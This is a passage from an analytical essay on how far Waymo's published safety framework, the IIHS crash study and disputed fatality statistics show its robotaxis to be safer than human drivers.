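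That limit matters when Waymo uses such models in public. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at 6 miles per hour, after braking from 17. Waymo used its earlier model to argue that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). But the earlier model didn't reproduce a driver's behaviour in the run-up to a crash, so it couldn't show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly near a school.

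Waymo offers the research code for its new model under a non-commercial licence that allows research and benchmarking for publication. Researchers can therefore test the model as a standard of comparison, which fits Victor's invitation to replicate and extend the company's work.

### What outsiders can check

In his ITU slides, Victor presents the crash and insurance comparisons alongside the acceptance criteria and NIEON, which suggests that he sees them as parts of one argument. Waymo has published the framework and the criteria, but withholds the completed safety case as commercially sensitive.

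This reason has some merit. Publishing the complete case could give rivals the results of years of Waymo's work on test scenarios and give attackers a list of unresolved weaknesses. Employees might also write less candidly about limitations if they expected competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read the document.

Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application and related emails secret. An anonymous requester had asked the DMV for the documents in October 2021, then challenged Waymo's redactions, The Next Web (2022) reported. According to The Verge, Waymo called the information a trade secret and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order rather than a final judgment.

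Commercial secrecy doesn't obviously justify withholding everything, though. Waymo could, for instance, publish a predicted injury rate for a major release without revealing its code or scenarios, and readers could later compare it with the observed rate. Favarò and colleagues include no targets or quantitative benchmarks in the 2025 paper. They say this is because industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, not because the figures are confidential. They do point to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some of its targets.

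Outsiders can use what Waymo has published to judge whether the criteria leave out an important hazard, test the simulated drivers against human data, and check crash rates after release. But they can't tell how a particular release scored on all twelve criteria or how the board weighed a poor result. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections, and began restoring the service in late July, but cars then entered closures again. Outsiders can't tell from the published criteria whether Waymo's tests had missed such closures or the board had known of the weakness and accepted the risk.

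An outside audit covers part of this gap. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed its safety case programme by reading policy documents and interviewing staff. The auditors found that the programme satisfied an international standard and followed industry guidance. This is evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and follows it, but Waymo didn't say in the announcement that TÜV SÜD had repeated the tests or agreed with any release decision. Gatik, a driverless freight company, promised more openness in 2024, when it commissioned an outside audit of its safety case and said the findings would be public, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024).

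Aurora published its safety case framework in August 2021, more than a year and a half before Waymo, and its spokesperson told Hawkins in 2023 that the company was "excited to see Waymo follow suit". Aurora's top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads, is close to Waymo's, but Aurora divides it differently, requiring its vehicles to be proficient, fail-safe, resilient, continuously improving and trustworthy. Aurora published the top four levels of claims and said it was still developing the evidence internally. Victor hoped to get competitors moving in the same direction, and Aurora already was in its use of safety cases. The two frameworks show how each company organises its argument, but very little about which one has the safer vehicles.

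## What critics dispute and what outside studies found

Because Waymo keeps its safety case private, most of the public argument is about crash rates, and Waymo employees wrote most of the studies that calculate them. In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre. "I haven't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis," Liu said of autonomous vehicle safety, adding that Waymo chooses what to share.

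### Who does the counting

Waymo decides which of its crashes are comparable with those of human drivers, builds the human benchmark and supplies the mileage data. A sceptic would want someone outside the company to check whether it classified the crashes in its own favour.

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, published the study *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving or weren't crashes, which left 736.

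Waymo's researchers scale up the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the automated vehicles' minor crashes. They read each crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

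Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed, including the "maybe" cases. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The researchers excluded freeways from both rates.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
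| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo had two crashes in about half a million miles in Austin, so its true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The San Francisco result is more certain, but a Poisson interval still ranges from 4% to 58% below the human rate. Phoenix has a large effect on the total, and the human rate there is probably higher because Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. In the other three areas combined, Waymo's rate is about 46% below the human rate, weighted by Waymo's mileage.

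The choice of human benchmark also makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's hub uses 6.71. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is arguably fairer for a taxi fleet in a dense city. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76% below the lower benchmark, based on five crashes.

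The study's most obvious weakness is its subjective coding. The companies write the accounts and redact part, or sometimes all, of the text. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives a reason to worry about the wording. In that paper, a language model read such accounts and identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

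Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements of which crashes were reportable against the federal data, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They took this to mean that their count was, if anything, too high. But the 16% amounts to about 92 crashes, and the three groups together had about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count were too low in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

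About half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which helps explain why injury crashes were 81% lower. It doesn't affect the 68% figure, which covers crashes of every severity. Across all operators, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes to empty vehicles.

The study also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Overstated mileage could account for the whole difference only if Waymo had reported more than three times the miles it drove. That is hard to believe of a company that regulators watch closely, but a smaller error would be harder to notice.

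Two of the study's authors, Teoh and Kidd, wrote the RAVE checklist with Victor and others, although Riexinger did not. The institute's research chief, David Zuby, praises Waymo's openness on its hub. The institute paid for the study, and there is no sign that Waymo influenced the coding. The count is independent, but the people who made it already agreed with Waymo's researchers about much of what makes a comparison fair. The paper is a preprint and has been submitted to a journal.

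### Deaths

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that nobody can yet know whether Waymo saves lives. He called the company's claims that it does "hype" in his post *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. The post is undated, but its mention of 50,000 paid rides a week suggests mid-2024.

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. Seeing no deaths in N miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/N. To show that its death rate is lower than a human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death.

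Koopman rounded the human rate to one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Under the 3/N rule, Waymo would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. At 50,000 rides a week and five miles a ride, it would drive 13 million miles a year and need 23 years, which he rounded to 20. Waymo grew much faster than that and had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. But the 3/N rule applies only if there are no deaths, and there had been some.

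The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, describes two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him or her. A third person died in August 2026, after the period the hub covers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) cites police as saying that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

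How these deaths compare with the human record depends on the unit. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gave Waymo a worse record than average American drivers. Waymo had driven 127 million miles with two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Bloomberg corrected the human figure two weeks after publication. The Argument reported that the original figure was 123 million, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

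Even after the correction, the two figures were not directly comparable, because the human figure counts deaths and Waymo's counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The Argument calculated that American drivers travel about 56 million miles for each vehicle involved in a fatal crash. Waymo's figure of 64 million miles was slightly better.

For city streets, the local crash rate is a better comparison than a national average. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in Waymo's areas, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the two crashes above were Waymo's only ones through June 2026, it had a third as many as expected for human drivers. When six are expected, two or fewer would happen by chance about 6% of the time, which just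 misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If Waymo had a third crash, the comparable figure, for three or fewer, would be 15%.

Counting involvement also treats a stationary car that someone else hits the same as a car that runs someone over. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. By this method, the three-vehicle and seven-vehicle crashes gave Waymo 0.47 deaths over 127 million miles, compared with about 1.6 expected at the national rate for human drivers. A single pedestrian death, however, would have raised Waymo's total to 1.47 and erased most of the difference.

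Victor doesn't dispute the main criticism. He told Zipper that Waymo still lacked the mileage to draw "statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone". Waymo instead offers indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can't reveal kinds of fatal mistake that human drivers don't make.

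The Argument's inference from other crashes is stronger. If a fleet has far fewer serious injuries and airbag deployments, it will probably have fewer deaths too. Liu suggested this could fail because robotaxi passengers might not wear seat belts. Teoh and colleagues found at least one unbelted person in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in their sample. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the death count doesn't yet prove it.

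### Whether the evidence settles the matter

Zipper, a senior fellow at MIT's Mobility Initiative, doubted the claims about deaths and also concluded that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver. That conclusion doesn't follow for Waymo, because crashes, unlike deaths, are common enough to settle the question. Six months later, the institute's study supported The Argument on this point.

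Zipper's conclusion is more reasonable for robotaxis in general, because a good record at one company is weak evidence about another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two fleets with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the drivers' and Cruise's was higher.

Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, who regularly reviews Waymo's crash reports, told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious that Waymo should release for its crash statistics but didn't. He agreed that the analysis would be more credible from someone else, but said "no one else has picked up the baton". The Argument's writer disclosed having a wife who works at Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo. Liu also wanted experiments that control for weather and road conditions, which downloadable crash data can't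 provide.

Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a bad one could make a safe fleet dangerous. Waymo replies on its hub that splitting the mileage into smaller periods weakens the statistics, and that researchers often pool different versions of a safety technology. Both are right, because resetting the count often would leave too few crashes to analyse and pooling could hide a recent decline in safety. A compromise is to look at each year separately. In the institute's data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so a good early record wasn't hiding a worse recent one.

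Zipper also pointed out that safer cars could still cause more crashes if people travelled more. If automated cars were 20% safer and total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo replies that with crash reductions above 80%, driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates the required increase. At an 82% reduction, each mile carries 18% of the human risk, so driving would have to increase more than fivefold. This calculation doesn't cover people who switch from trains and buses, which are much safer than driving.

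Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, reached a much less favourable result from crash counts. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), her study of crashes from December 2021 to November 2023 found that Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles. Average human drivers had 224, ride-hail drivers had nearly 1,400, and Cruise and Zoox had as many as 3,000 and 4,000. "At best, they are on par with rideshare drivers," she said of Waymo. Land Line added that the differences in crash rates were not statistically significant.

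Waymo warns on its hub that the federal reports include trivial contacts, a caution that applies to Cummings's figures, though the hub doesn't name her. In the institute's sample, only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Applying that share to Cummings's figure for Waymo gives about 180 crashes per 100 million miles, below her human rate. Her human rate is close to the national figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles and well below the figure of 330 crashed vehicles, so it may count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which would have biased the comparison further against Waymo.

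Cummings's account of causes is more useful than her comparison of rates. In nearly half of the crashes, another driver rear-ended the automated car, about twice the share for human-driven cars. She blames "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. A company can therefore truthfully report that its car was hit from behind even when the car's braking caused the crash.

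A high share of such crashes doesn't mean a high rate, though. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones, although that difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. The much smaller reduction in being rear-ended could reflect a braking problem, but a car also has less control over the driver behind it. The institute's sample was too small to test every claim on Waymo's hub. It included three cyclist crashes, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and one pedestrian crash.

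Cummings also raises an objection about the remote workers who help Waymo's cars when they get stuck. Their help doesn't make the crash rates wrong, because the rates already include its effect, but it makes them less useful for predicting what happens when many cars need help at once. This happened in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo replied that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance, but outsiders can't learn from an audit of procedures how often the cars rely on that assistance.

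Waymo is less careful in its publicity than in its papers. In its post of 24 September 2026, it wrote that "the data is unequivocal: at least 841 people" had avoided injury. A footnote explains that 841 is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, with at least one injured person assumed for each. That assumption is cautious, but "at least" also presents the number of crashes as a minimum, when it is an uncertain estimate that depends on the 32% adjustment for unreported human crashes. Without the adjustment, the estimate falls to about 510. The evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes is nevertheless very strong.

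The post links to the data and methods, so it meets Victor's demand for openness. Its wording wouldn't be acceptable in a peer-reviewed paper, which would have to give the uncertainty beside the number. The Waymo Team signed the post, and Victor's name isn't on it. He also made a confident claim to Zipper in January, of "more than a ten-fold reduction in serious injury or worse crashes", but it named a measured outcome, and he separately conceded the limits of the evidence on deaths.

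### Voluntary or compulsory disclosure

In October 2025, Tekedra Mawakana complained that other companies don't tell the public what is happening with their fleets. Her complaint was self-interested, but outside researchers agree with it. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reported in July 2026 that Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Joseph Young, a spokesman for the insurers' institute, told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services "to draw any conclusions".

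Teoh and colleagues, for example, judged ten Zoox crashes to be police-reportable, including those with a supervising driver. Ten crashes would be a better record than Waymo's over 10 million miles but a terrible one over 1 million, and the public cannot tell which mileage is closer to the truth.

The June 2025 change to the Standing General Order raised the damage threshold to roughly the level at which people must report a crash to the police, so researchers have fewer scrapes to sort through. But it didn't address human drivers' unreported crashes or require mileage data. It also removed the postcode from the reporting form, although the field returned in September. Waymo's downloads have the same gap.

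Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also ask for a clearly marked main record for each crash, standard descriptions of damage, and a ban on redacting a whole account. Reports should distinguish between a remote worker who drives the car and one who only advises it. They say their own method can't keep up as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counted 2,450 relevant incidents from 2021 to 2026, about two-thirds of them after the institute's study period.

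The institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) he said the current system for collecting data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" if driverless fleets grow much larger. Some supporters of the technology also want the system changed. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that one of them, Dr. Slotkin, wants federal rules on reporting crash rates and mileage, and independent checks of the data.

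Companies might object that monthly mileage would show competitors where they are expanding. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city and has kept growing, so the harm can't be very large. Requiring companies to report miles also wouldn't govern how their cars drive, so Victor could support it and still object to prescriptive rules.

Mandatory reports still depend on the honesty of the company that files them. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened.
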